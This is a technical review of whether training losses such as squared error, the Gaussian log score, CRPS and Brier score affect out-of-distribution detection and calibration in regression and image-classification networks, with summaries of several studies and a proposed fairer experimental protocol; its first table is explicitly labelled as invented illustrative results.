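You would learn little about whether CRPS itself improves detection by training one network with squared error and another with CRPS, then using the predicted spread to detect unfamiliar inputs. The squared-error network doesn't output a spread, and giving it a constant one yields an AUROC of 50%, so the CRPS network would win by doing any better than guessing.

Such an experiment compares a detector with no detector. To isolate the effect of the loss, you have to combine each loss with each score. For the missing combination, you can freeze the squared-error network after training and use its internal features to fit a second output to its squared errors on held-out data. This gives the network a spread that varies with the input but did not affect what the network learned.

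Here are some invented results, as AUROC in percent:

| Training loss | Predicted spread | Disagreement between means | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, constant spread | 50 | 84 | 88 |
| Squared error, spread fitted afterwards | 74 | 84 | 88 |
| Gaussian log score | 75 | 85 | 87 |
| Gaussian CRPS | 76 | 84 | 88 |

Of the 26 points between 50 and 76, 24 come from having a spread output at all, and the other 2 could easily be chance. Comparing only those two scores, the obvious experiment, would make CRPS look responsible for all 26. The best detector in the table works just as well with squared error. If CRPS raised the last column by ten points, that would be good evidence that it had taught the network more useful features, because feature distance doesn't use the predicted distribution.

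### A fairer protocol

The comparison needs at least three ensembles, one trained with squared error, one with the Gaussian log score and one with CRPS. The disagreement score should use the same formula for every ensemble, such as the variance of the means. You can also report the CRPS excess risk for the networks that output distributions, but comparing it only with the variance of a squared-error ensemble would again change both the training loss and the disagreement formula.

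To isolate the effect of the loss, the networks should have the same architecture, training data, weight decay and output parametrisation. Fishkov and colleagues trained two otherwise similar networks with the log score on a small sine-shaped dataset. When the network output the mean and variance, the predicted variance collapsed in regions away from the data. With the natural parametrisation, it stayed roughly constant there. If a study changed both the loss and the parametrisation, researchers could easily attribute this difference to the loss.

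**Each loss should get the same tuning effort.** Trying the same number of settings for each loss is fairer than using the same learning rate, since the losses can have gradients of very different sizes. The settings should be chosen on held-out familiar data, and the unfamiliar test sets should have no role in tuning. Choosing by CRPS alone would favour networks that are too confident, so the comparison should include a check of whether the conclusion changes when settings are chosen by the log score.

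**Each repetition needs a whole new ensemble.** The five networks in an ensemble count as one repetition because together they produce only one disagreement score per input. Three losses, five networks per ensemble and five repetitions therefore require 75 networks. This is practical for small networks but not for large ones, and Hofman and colleagues used three runs in their ImageNet benchmark. In the mosaic experiment, the gap between CRPS and squared error was half a point and the standard deviation was about one point, so a single run would have been little help in choosing between them.

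**The protocol here needs both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs because it includes feature distance.** Hofman and colleagues used two collections of each. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that simple probability-based scores did well on near-OOD images but poorly on far-OOD ones, while the Mahalanobis score struggled with near-OOD images. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) found that the two kinds of test ranked methods almost identically on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.92. The results probably differ because the 2026 study compared fourteen ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, whereas the 2025 study also compared quite different types of score.

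**Unfamiliar test inputs should be absent from the training data.** *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the network's training data and the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. After Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. A simpler check can spot this mistake without retraining. If a simple classifier that sees the labels separates the "unfamiliar" class perfectly but every ordinary detector does badly, that class may have been in the training data. The check flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image collections, and Balachandran attributes this to the pair being hard to separate, not to overlap with the training data.

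**The test should report detection, calibration and accuracy separately.** It can use AUROC and FPR95 for detection, the coverage of the 90% intervals for calibration, and the root mean squared error for accuracy. When unfamiliar inputs have correct outcomes, as with a known road sign at night, it should measure calibration and accuracy on them as well as on familiar inputs. Otherwise it could miss that a loss improved detection by making the network's predictions worse. Suppose CRPS raised the AUROC from 80% to 85% but doubled the error on shifted inputs. A carmaker whose car can stop when it detects an unfamiliar input might accept this, but a weather service that has to issue a forecast every day would not.

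### Do uncertainty scores answer the right question?

Even a fair comparison measures only how well a score separates two groups of inputs, and Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores aren't designed to do that. They warn that a classifier's uncertainty measures only doubt between known labels. Similarly, feature distance measures only whether the features are unusual.

They support this with familiar photographs that show objects from several ImageNet classes. The classifiers were rightly unsure which label to choose, so the uncertainty scores could barely separate these photographs from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 60%. Feature distance failed in another test, which used a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. That task didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

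They also argue that replacing total uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty is not enough. With unlimited familiar data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this by training one layer on fixed features to recognise three classes. As the training set grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

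This argument is strong for small models like that layer, but it only partly applies to flexible networks. More data can remove all epistemic uncertainty only if the data determine every parameter that matters. In the ReLU example, no number of inputs below 2 would determine w, so an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would still be large at x = 5. In practice, ensembles only roughly approximate this ideal, and weight decay can make all the networks agree on an answer that no data support.

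A more practical approach is to use the classifier's own uncertainty to withhold doubtful predictions on familiar inputs, and a separate OOD detector to reject unfamiliar ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests this idea on recordings of brain activity. On familiar recordings, keeping the 88.1% with the lowest uncertainty gave a performance of 83.8%, compared with 80.8% for the OOD detector, which kept nearly everything. With distorted recordings mixed in, the uncertainty score still kept 89.2% of the inputs, and performance fell to 69.3%. The OOD detector kept only 49.5%, but performance on those was 80.7%.

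### Is detection a good test of epistemic uncertainty?

Paplhám and colleagues make a related objection to using detection as a yardstick. If you knew the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the best possible detector would score each input by

density among unfamiliar inputs / density among familiar inputs.

They define epistemic uncertainty as the part of the error that a perfect predictor would avoid, but this ratio involves neither the outcomes nor the network's errors.

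The ratio also shows why no score is best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones N(2, 1). The ratio rises with x, so x itself is the best score, with an AUROC of 92%. If the unfamiliar inputs follow N(−2, 1) instead, the same score has an AUROC of 8%. The distance from zero has an AUROC of 86% in both cases. It is a sensible choice when you don't know which case to expect, though it isn't the best score in either. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real networks. Choosing the feature directions that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images improved the Mahalanobis score on that set by more than 10 points on average, but in one example the same directions made it worse on other sets.

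To test whether this matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues compared the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about fifty people. They treated the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution, which let them measure the avoidable error on every image. They then ranked the methods by how well their epistemic uncertainty identified this error, and separately by how well it detected unfamiliar images. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD ones. On photographs of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

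These results are a good reason not to treat a high AUROC as proof that a network measures its epistemic uncertainty correctly. But the avoidable error was measured on familiar pictures, so a method that ranked low on that test could still be useful on unfamiliar pictures. The test also needs many labels per input, which few datasets have. If the aim is to flag unfamiliar inputs, AUROC measures that directly, whatever the score represents.

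Researchers have responded in different ways. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) reports detection only as an additional experiment, not as part of its evaluation of epistemic uncertainty. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps detection in its evaluation, notes the objection of Li and colleagues, and also checks how often its sets of predicted distributions contain the true one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses detection only to compare scores computed from the same trained model, and doesn't claim that any of them is a reliable detector in general. Comparing training losses means comparing different trained models, so it needs the repeated ensembles and the feature-distance baseline.

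## Results for networks that predict numbers

Fair tests of whether the training loss affects OOD detection, like the one outlined above, seem to be rare for regression networks. A short literature search found none that compared squared error, the log score and CRPS, although some may exist. The closest, from 2021, compares the log score with the energy score in object detectors. Other studies show how predicted spreads behave on unfamiliar inputs, but they changed the architecture or the detection score along with the loss, or measured calibration instead of detection.

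### Three losses for drawing boxes

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. The box consists of four numbers, the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, extended three well-known detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, to output a four-dimensional Gaussian for each box. They trained each detector with three different losses for the box:

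- **The log score.**
- **The energy score**, estimated from 1,000 random draws. To save time, they compared each draw only with the next one, which takes 999 distances instead of almost 500,000.
- **Direct moment matching**, which is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the error of the mean, plus the difference between the predicted variance and the squared error.

Moment matching can make the predicted variance too small, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the penalty is |y − μ| + |σ² − (y − μ)²|, the errors are Gaussian and the predicted mean μ is correct. The average penalty is then lowest when σ² equals the median squared error, which makes the predicted standard deviation about a third too small. The resulting 90% intervals would contain only 73% of the outcomes.

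Harakeh and Waslander trained all nine combinations on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled object classes. They tested them on new COCO pictures, on the same pictures with 18 kinds of corruption, and on 9,351 pictures of COCO classes from another collection, OpenImages. For the OOD test, they used 1,852 OpenImages pictures with no COCO classes, which they checked by hand.

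The table gives the calibration error of the boxes, where lower is better.

| Detector and test pictures | Log score | Moment matching | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | 0.0512 | 0.0091 | 0.0068 |
| DETR, OpenImages | 0.0331 | 0.0171 | 0.0167 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 0.0242 | 0.0102 | 0.0059 |
| RetinaNet, OpenImages | 0.0176 | 0.0189 | 0.0138 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.0049 | 0.0112 | 0.0051 |
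| Faster R-CNN, OpenImages | 0.0133 | 0.0229 | 0.0121 |

On COCO, the energy score greatly improved the calibration of DETR and RetinaNet, but not of Faster R-CNN. Harakeh and Waslander attribute this to the boxes each detector trains on. DETR trains on many boxes that barely overlap the real object, and Faster R-CNN on very few. The more of these boxes a detector trained on, the wider its predictions became under the log score, even for accurate boxes. With the energy score, the spread was similar in all three detectors. This fits the asymmetry between the losses, since the log score penalises a spread that is too wide less heavily.

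The advantage of the energy score shrinks on OpenImages. For DETR, the log score's calibration error is 7.5 times the energy score's on COCO but only twice as large on OpenImages. This is probably because errors grow on shifted images, so a spread that was too wide on COCO is closer to correct. The wide predictions of DETR and RetinaNet also scored better on badly placed boxes, though worse on well-placed ones, which were more common.

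Moment matching gave better calibration than the log score in three of the six rows, even though it is improper. A proper loss guarantees only that the true distribution minimises the expected loss, and training may end up far from that minimum.

### The same OOD result with every loss

Harakeh and Waslander then looked at the entropy of the predicted boxes, which is higher when the predicted Gaussian is wider. With all three losses, entropy was highest on the pictures without COCO classes, lower on the shifted pictures and lowest on COCO itself.

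This result supports giving a network a variance output, but not choosing the energy score, or by extension CRPS, because the log score and even an improper loss produced the same ordering. The three losses have in common only that they train the predicted spread to reflect the size of the errors on familiar pictures.

The experiment also limited how much the new losses could change what the networks learned. DETR started from weights already trained for 500 passes over the data with its usual point-prediction loss, then trained for only 50 passes with the new one. The other two detectors switched gradually, and the new loss carried less than half the weight for the first 79% of training. Training with a distributional loss from the start might produce different features, which could be better or worse.

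The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the loss, because two networks may differ in the form of their output as well. For each combination, Harakeh and Waslander trained one version that could represent correlations between the four coordinates and one that couldn't, and reported the better of the two. They had a good reason, since RetinaNet failed to converge with the log score and correlations.

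They conclude that variance networks can reliably capture dataset shift. Their evidence is a set of histograms, without an AUROC, and histograms in the right order can still overlap heavily. For example, if the entropies in two groups are Gaussian with the same standard deviation and means half a standard deviation apart, the AUROC is only 64%.

The histograms also include only false positives, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object by more than 10%. A car's detector cannot identify which of its boxes are false positives, so the car would need a score that works on all boxes.

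Third, entropy depends on the unit of length. Enlarging a picture to twice its width and height raises the entropy of a four-number box by 2.8, although the relative uncertainty is unchanged. Differences in picture or object size between COCO and OpenImages could therefore account for some of the gap.

### Spreads outside the range of training

The same detectors also show how a learned variance can fail. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN train mainly on boxes with an overlap of 50% to 90%. In that range, their entropy fell as the boxes improved, as it should. But below 50%, the worst boxes had lower entropy than somewhat better ones, and above about 90%, entropy rose as the boxes improved. DETR trains on boxes of every quality, and its entropy fell steadily throughout. Changing the loss did not fix the problem in RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

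Harakeh and Waslander link this to an earlier finding in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019). Detlefsen and his co-authors drew points from a wavy curve, with inputs between 0 and 10 and noise that grew with the input. They trained a network to output a mean and a variance, using the Gaussian log score. Inside the training range, the mean fitted the curve almost perfectly, but the variance was too small. The variance also did not increase outside that range, where the mean was badly wrong.

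They fixed the second fault by changing the architecture. Their network stores a set of points that represent the training inputs, and calculates the distance from each new input to the nearest of them. The predicted variance is then

(1 − ν) × learned variance + ν × η,

where ν rises from almost 0 to 1 as the distance grows, and η is a value that the developer chooses in advance. In the sine example, you could set η to 0.53, the variance of all the training outcomes together. The predicted standard deviation would then be 0.2 near the data, 0.53 at the distance where ν is one half, and 0.73 far away.

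On the wavy curve, this network was the only one of six methods that learned the changing noise, avoided underestimating it and predicted a high variance outside the data. The other five included a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process, a statistical model designed so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The network still trained with a log score, but for a Student's t distribution instead of a Gaussian. Its rising variance came from the distance calculation and from η, which fits the argument that something other than the loss has to determine the output where there are no data.

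Detlefsen and colleagues also tested their changes one at a time on four standard datasets. The distance-based variance improved the log score less than two other changes, one to how training examples are selected and one to how uncertainty about the variance itself is represented. This isn't surprising, because the test inputs resembled the training inputs, so the tests could hardly measure performance on unfamiliar inputs. Distances also tend to become less informative when inputs have many dimensions, and Detlefsen and colleagues warn that their method may not suit such data.

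The entropy of the object detectors may have risen on pictures of unfamiliar classes because these pictures share features with difficult familiar ones. COCO contains many objects with unclear edges, and a network can learn to predict a wide spread for them. An unfamiliar object whose edges are hard to place would then get a wide spread too. A single input number outside its training range has no such features to share. If this explanation is right, the predicted spread should detect unfamiliar inputs that look difficult and miss those that look easy.

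### Interval coverage on real images

The largest test of regression uncertainty on shifted images is also a few years old. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, compared five ways of producing 90% prediction intervals:

- a single network trained with squared error, with intervals of constant width
- an ensemble of five squared-error networks, with widths based on their disagreement
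- a single network trained with the Gaussian log score
- an ensemble of five of those
- a network trained to output the 5% and 95% quantiles

All the methods used the same basic image network and training settings. Gustafsson and his co-authors adjusted each method on held-out familiar images until its intervals contained exactly 90% of the outcomes. Any loss of coverage on the test images was therefore due to the shift.

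In one synthetic task, the network counts cells in a microscope picture. When training and test pictures came from the same distribution, every method's coverage was close to 90%. The researchers then trained only on pictures with 50 to 150 cells and tested on ones with 1 to 200. Coverage fell to about 54% for the single Gaussian network and 59% for the Gaussian ensemble. If the test counts are spread evenly, about half lie inside the training range. If coverage there stayed at 90%, the single network's intervals contained only about one in six of the counts outside the range, and the ensemble's about one in four.

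Coverage also fell short on all six real tasks:

| Task | Change between training and testing | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different scans from one collection | 82–89% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria to Australia | About 82% at best |
| Area of buildings, from the air | Two American cities to a more rural part of Europe | About 81% at best |
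| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts to relaxed ones | 60–80% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Different hospitals | 55–70% for most methods |

Training networks to predict distributions did not prevent overconfidence in this benchmark. On the cell nuclei, the squared-error network with constant intervals had the best coverage. Across the real tasks, the two ensembles did best overall. One used squared error and the other the log score, so adding networks helped more consistently than changing the loss. The benchmark didn't include CRPS. The quantile loss is related, but it covers only two quantiles, whereas CRPS covers all of them.

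Gustafsson and colleagues also let the Gaussian network withhold predictions on inputs that seemed unfamiliar. They tried three scores on the same trained network: its predicted variance, the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, and the density of the training features around the input. For each score, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images.

On the synthetic tasks, withholding predictions with high predicted variance barely improved coverage. Withholding them based on feature density worked far better. In the cell-counting task with the restricted range, this raised coverage from about 54% to 89% by rejecting nearly half the pictures, roughly the share with unfamiliar counts. Using distance to the nearest training examples also helped, but less.

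Feature density performed much worse on the real tasks. For the heart volumes, it rejected 29% of the test images, but coverage on the rest rose only from 73% to 75%, so even a good detector may leave the remaining predictions overconfident. Feature density still consistently beat predicted variance, which suggests that a network with a variance output may need a separate detector.

### Training the spread in other ways

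A loss can produce uncertainty estimates that stay reliable under distribution shift without being a proper scoring rule. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2021) proposed the second-moment loss, which builds on dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, turning one network into many subnetworks. In ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, every subnetwork is trained to predict the outcome, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. Because the subnetworks all have the same target, that spread tends to be too small.

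The new loss assigns the two jobs separately. If f is the prediction of the full network and f̃ that of a subnetwork, the loss is

(f − y)² + β(|f̃ − f| − |f − y|)².

The first term trains the full network to predict the mean. The second trains each subnetwork to make a prediction as far from the full network's as the outcome was. If the noise is Gaussian and the full network predicts the true mean, the second term is lowest when every subnetwork's prediction is 0.8 standard deviations from that mean, so even perfect training would leave the spread about 20% too narrow.

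Sicking and colleagues tested the second-moment loss on 13 tabular datasets. They created shifts by leaving part of the data out of training, either a range of outcomes or a range along the direction in which the inputs vary most. On familiar data, the second-moment loss tied for the best calibration with a Gaussian network trained on the log score and an ensemble of five such networks. Under the shifts, the single Gaussian network was less well calibrated than the other two, which had the smallest calibration errors in three of the four kinds of shift.

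These results concern calibration, not detection of out-of-distribution inputs. They also don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the second-moment network measures spread across subnetworks, whereas the Gaussian network outputs the spread directly. Sicking and colleagues attribute the greater stability to building uncertainty into the network's structure.

Evidential networks are another alternative to an ensemble. *Evidential Deep Learning* (Schreck, Gagne and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in weather research. One task was to predict friction and the exchange of heat and moisture between the ground and the air from measurements on a Dutch tower. The two approaches were similarly accurate, but the evidential networks' total uncertainty was better calibrated overall. The ensembles of Gaussian networks tended to predict too narrow a spread.

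However, the evidential networks classed most of the uncertainty as epistemic, while the ensembles classed most of it as aleatoric. A division that depends so strongly on the method is a poor guide to which inputs are unfamiliar. The division also depended on λ, the weight of the regularisation term, as expected from the theoretical criticisms. Each of the three predicted quantities needed its own network and its own λ to be well calibrated, and even small changes in λ could alter how epistemic uncertainty varied over the day.

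Schreck and colleagues found that networks with similar overall calibration could give different uncertainty estimates at extreme values, where those estimates would matter most for detection. They did not test OOD detection. They warn that the estimated uncertainty may become too small when the data change, for example if a network is trained on analyses of past weather and then applied to forecasts.

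### Recent benchmarks

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), the newest large benchmark for OOD detection in regression, trained four kinds of network to predict properties such as stiffness or refractive index from a material's crystal structure. It left groups of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, out of training and tested whether 15 detectors could recognise them. Each detector scored a trained network's features using measures such as distance or density.

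Across 264 combinations of task, network and group, the best detector had an average AUROC of 53.1%, barely better than guessing. Yu and her co-authors also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both groups, which a real detector wouldn't have. It averaged only 54.3%, although it separated the groups almost perfectly in a few cases. The features therefore often contained little information that a simple classifier could use to tell which materials were unfamiliar.

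This is a problem for the advice to use feature distance as a baseline with any training loss. Training an image classifier separates the features of different classes, and a distance score can use that separation. A network that predicts stiffness has no classes to separate, so it can give a carbide and an oxide similar features if they are equally stiff.

Part of the failure may be harmless, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the network's error was no larger on the unfamiliar group than on familiar materials. Where the error did increase, distance and density scores tended to have a higher AUROC the larger the increase was. But when Yu and colleagues used the detectors to withhold predictions, even the best detector closed only 37% of the gap between withholding at random and withholding the worst predictions first.

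They did not vary the loss, and they deliberately left out ensembles and predicted distributions. It would be useful to know whether a network trained with CRPS learns features that distinguish these materials better. They cite a related benchmark, MatUQ (2026), in which Tan and colleagues found that large errors on unfamiliar materials persisted even when training accounted for uncertainty.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty methods on tasks that use pulse-sensor signals, including predicting blood pressure. The best method depended on the task, how they expressed the uncertainty and which calibration measure they used.

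Other recent work compares losses directly, and the differences can be large. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) trained the same Gaussian model with the log score and with the energy score to predict the solutions of two physical equations. On some measures, the results with the log score were up to 20 times worse. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), which predicts the forces between atoms, compared the log score with squared error instead, and the log score gave better calibration on all five datasets.

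These comparisons measure how well a network fits and describes its data. They give reason to expect that the loss could affect detection indirectly, which makes the missing experiment worth running. Some of the networks for that experiment may already exist, since *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026) compares the energy score, the log score and squared error on one task.

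### The studies side by side

The last column shows whether a study changed the loss while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | Losses compared | Detection score | Shift | Result | Loss isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harakeh and Waslander | Log score, energy score, moment matching | Entropy of the predicted box | Pictures without any training class | Highest entropy on OOD pictures with all three losses; no AUROC | Mostly, but the form of the covariance could differ |
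| Detlefsen and colleagues | Log scores for Gaussian and Student's t distributions | Predicted variance, shown on a plot | Inputs outside the training range | Variance rose reliably only with the distance-based design | No, the architecture changed too |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Squared error, log score, quantile loss | Variance, feature density and feature distance, on log-score networks only | New countries, hospitals and ranges of outcomes | All methods overconfident; feature density better than variance | Partly for coverage, not for detection |
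| Sicking and colleagues | Squared error with dropout, log score, second-moment loss | None; measured calibration | Ranges of inputs or outcomes left out | Second-moment loss about as good as an ensemble | No, the source of the spread changed too |
| Schreck and colleagues | Evidential loss, log score | None; measured calibration | None beyond later years at the same site | Evidential networks better calibrated, but sensitive to λ | No, single networks against ensembles |
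| Yu and colleagues | None | 15 scores based on features | Groups of materials left out | Best average AUROC 53.1% | Not varied |

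## Results for classifiers and language models

Almost every image classifier already trains with cross-entropy, a strictly proper scoring rule, yet ordinary classifiers are not cautious on unfamiliar inputs. A proper score is therefore not enough to make a network cautious. The theorem about ReLU classifiers predicts overconfidence far from their training data, and Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that overconfidence grew as images became more corrupted.

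Classifiers can be badly overconfident even on familiar kinds of images. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained a network with cross-entropy on 2,000 photographs from 100 classes. On new photographs of the same classes, it was right 25% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 33 percentage points. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

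The cause is overfitting, which can also make regression networks predict variances that are too small. Once a classifier has memorised its training labels, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the correct label from 90% to 99% on a training picture cuts the cross-entropy from 0.105 to 0.010, whether or not the extra confidence is justified on new pictures.

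So for classifiers, the useful comparison is between different proper scores, and between proper scores and losses that aren't proper.

### Which classification losses are proper

The table shows six common losses and a new one, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The last column gives the output with the lowest average loss when there are two classes and the more likely one has a true probability of 90%.

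| Loss | Penalty for one example | Proper? | Best output if the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | Strictly | 90% |
| Brier | Sum over classes of (probability − outcome)² | Strictly | 90% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y | No | 69% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Cross-entropy against softened labels | No | 86% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, exponent 0.5 | (1 − p_y^0.5) / 0.5 | No | 99% |
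| Absolute error | Sum over classes of \|probability − outcome\| | No | 100% |
| Generative cross-entropy | Cross-entropy relative to the rest of the batch | Strictly, under a mild condition | 90% |

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. With γ = 2, an example with p_y = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual cross-entropy. Raising an already high probability therefore reduces the loss very little, so the output that minimises the expected loss is underconfident.

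Label smoothing changes the labels instead. With K classes, the correct class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the network should give the correct class a probability of 91% even when the class of a picture is certain. The distortion is known exactly, so you could undo it by subtracting ε/K from each output and dividing by 1 − ε.

Improper losses such as focal loss can still improve calibration in practice. Networks trained on limited data tend to be overconfident, and focal loss pushes them towards underconfidence, so the two errors partly cancel. Researchers designed focal loss to concentrate training on hard examples, and began reporting in about 2020 that it also improved calibration.

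### Six losses on the same pictures

Zhan and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled comparisons for OOD detection. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six losses, using five random seeds for each loss and keeping the architecture, optimiser and data augmentation the same. They tested how well the entropy of the predicted probabilities separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) and from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers (far-OOD). The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column gives the ECE, in percentage points, of networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

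| Loss | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative cross-entropy | 87.22 ± 0.11 | 94.87 ± 1.33 | 6.82 |
| Brier | 86.79 ± 0.17 | 93.84 ± 0.50 | 7.65 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 86.60 ± 0.62 | 90.41 ± 2.09 | 9.61 |
| Focal | 86.36 ± 0.62 | 87.57 ± 3.20 | 4.48 |
| Cross-entropy | 86.24 ± 0.47 | 88.40 ± 3.43 | 7.82 |
| Absolute error | 86.18 ± 0.20 | 91.61 ± 1.00 | 9.17 |

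Brier against cross-entropy is the most interesting comparison for this topic because both losses are strictly proper and neither was the researchers' own invention. Brier was ahead by 0.55 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 points on house numbers. By Welch's t-test, if the two losses were equally good, gaps at least this large would occur about 6% of the time for CIFAR-100 and about 2% for house numbers. The house-numbers result is decent evidence of an advantage for Brier there, but it is weaker than it looks because many such comparisons could be made from the table.

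Networks trained with the Brier score were much more consistent across seeds than those trained with cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the AUROC on house numbers had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so two runs of the same code could easily differ by more than many published methods do. Zhan and colleagues report that some of the cross-entropy networks labelled house numbers with high confidence.

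Whether a loss is proper doesn't explain how the losses ranked. On house numbers, the three strictly proper losses came first, second and fifth. Absolute error is not proper, because its best output is always complete certainty, yet it beat cross-entropy by about three points, although seed variation could account for that gap.

Calibration doesn't explain the differences in detection either. Focal loss was the best calibrated, with the lowest ECE, but it also had the lowest AUROC on house numbers. Brier and cross-entropy were almost equally well calibrated but differed by five AUROC points on house numbers. Across the six losses, the rank correlation between good calibration and good detection of house numbers is −0.03. Six losses are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but enough to show that you can't pick a loss for detection by its calibration on familiar pictures.

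Brier may help partly because it stops pushing for confidence sooner than cross-entropy, but that can't be the whole explanation. With two classes, the two losses push equally hard on the network's scores when p_y is 50%, while at 99% cross-entropy pushes 25 times harder. But absolute error pushes twice as hard as cross-entropy at 99%, and networks trained with it did no worse on house numbers.

### What the new loss does

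Generative cross-entropy had the highest average AUROC in both tests. This loss divides the probability the network gives the correct class by the sum of the probabilities it gives that class across the training batch, then takes the negative logarithm. Suppose a batch has one cat and three other animals. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the cat and 0.1 for each of the others, the ratio is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. If it gives 0.5 for each of the others, the ratio falls to 0.375. Multiplying all four "cat" probabilities by the same factor leaves the ratio, and so the loss for the cat, unchanged.

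Zhan and colleagues prove that this loss is strictly proper with unlimited data, as long as no class's probability is a fixed weighted combination of the others'. They say the improved detection is consistent with this result. But cross-entropy has the same guarantee and detected house numbers less well, and the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the training distribution.

They also suggest that a confident answer has to stand out from the rest of the batch, which is hard when all the inputs are unfamiliar. This can't be the direct cause, because the training batches contained no unfamiliar pictures and the network scores each picture alone at test time. More likely, the loss changed which features the network learned. The loss also raised accuracy in all twelve of their small-data experiments, in one case from 14.9% to 24.4%, so it clearly affects more than the final probabilities.

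The training setup limits what we can conclude about the losses themselves. All six used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some better than others. Training also used MixUp and CutMix, which combine images and their labels. The resulting softer targets affect confidence separately from the loss, so the ranking could change without these methods.

### Losses that do not score probabilities

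Image classifiers can also learn without a scoring rule. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared cross-entropy with three alternatives:

- **Prototype loss** learns a central point for each class and turns the distances to these points into probabilities. It then applies cross-entropy, plus a term that pulls each picture towards its class centre.
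- **Triplet loss** trains the network to place two pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. It involves no probabilities.
- **Average precision loss** trains the network to rank pictures of a class above all other pictures. It depends on the order of the scores and not on their values as probabilities.

They used the same architecture throughout and trained five networks for each combination of loss and dataset. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it.

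| Training data | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Triplet | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2 / 91.0 | 87.9 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.3 | 88.8 / 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 80.0 / 79.9 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 79.3 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.5 / 91.2 | 80.8 / 89.7 | 74.4 / 84.7 | 82.5 / 90.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the two losses that don't score probabilities detected unfamiliar pictures slightly better than cross-entropy. With 100 or 200 classes, cross-entropy was usually ahead. Triplet loss did badly on these larger problems, but its networks also classified poorly there. On ImageNet-200, they classified 68% of pictures correctly, compared with 87% for cross-entropy.

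Genç and colleagues note that they compared pairs of losses and detection scores, not losses alone. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used entropy or the highest class probability. The networks trained with cross-entropy and average precision allow a more direct comparison, because both used entropy on all three datasets and their accuracies were within 0.2 points. In detection, average precision led by 0.6 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, and cross-entropy led by 0.6 to 2.8 points on the other two datasets. The choice between these two losses therefore had a small effect, and the better one depended on the dataset.

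Even this pair is imperfectly matched, because a ranking loss doesn't determine the overall scale of the scores, and entropy depends on that scale. Doubling all the scores preserves their order but makes the probabilities more extreme, which can change the order of the entropies.

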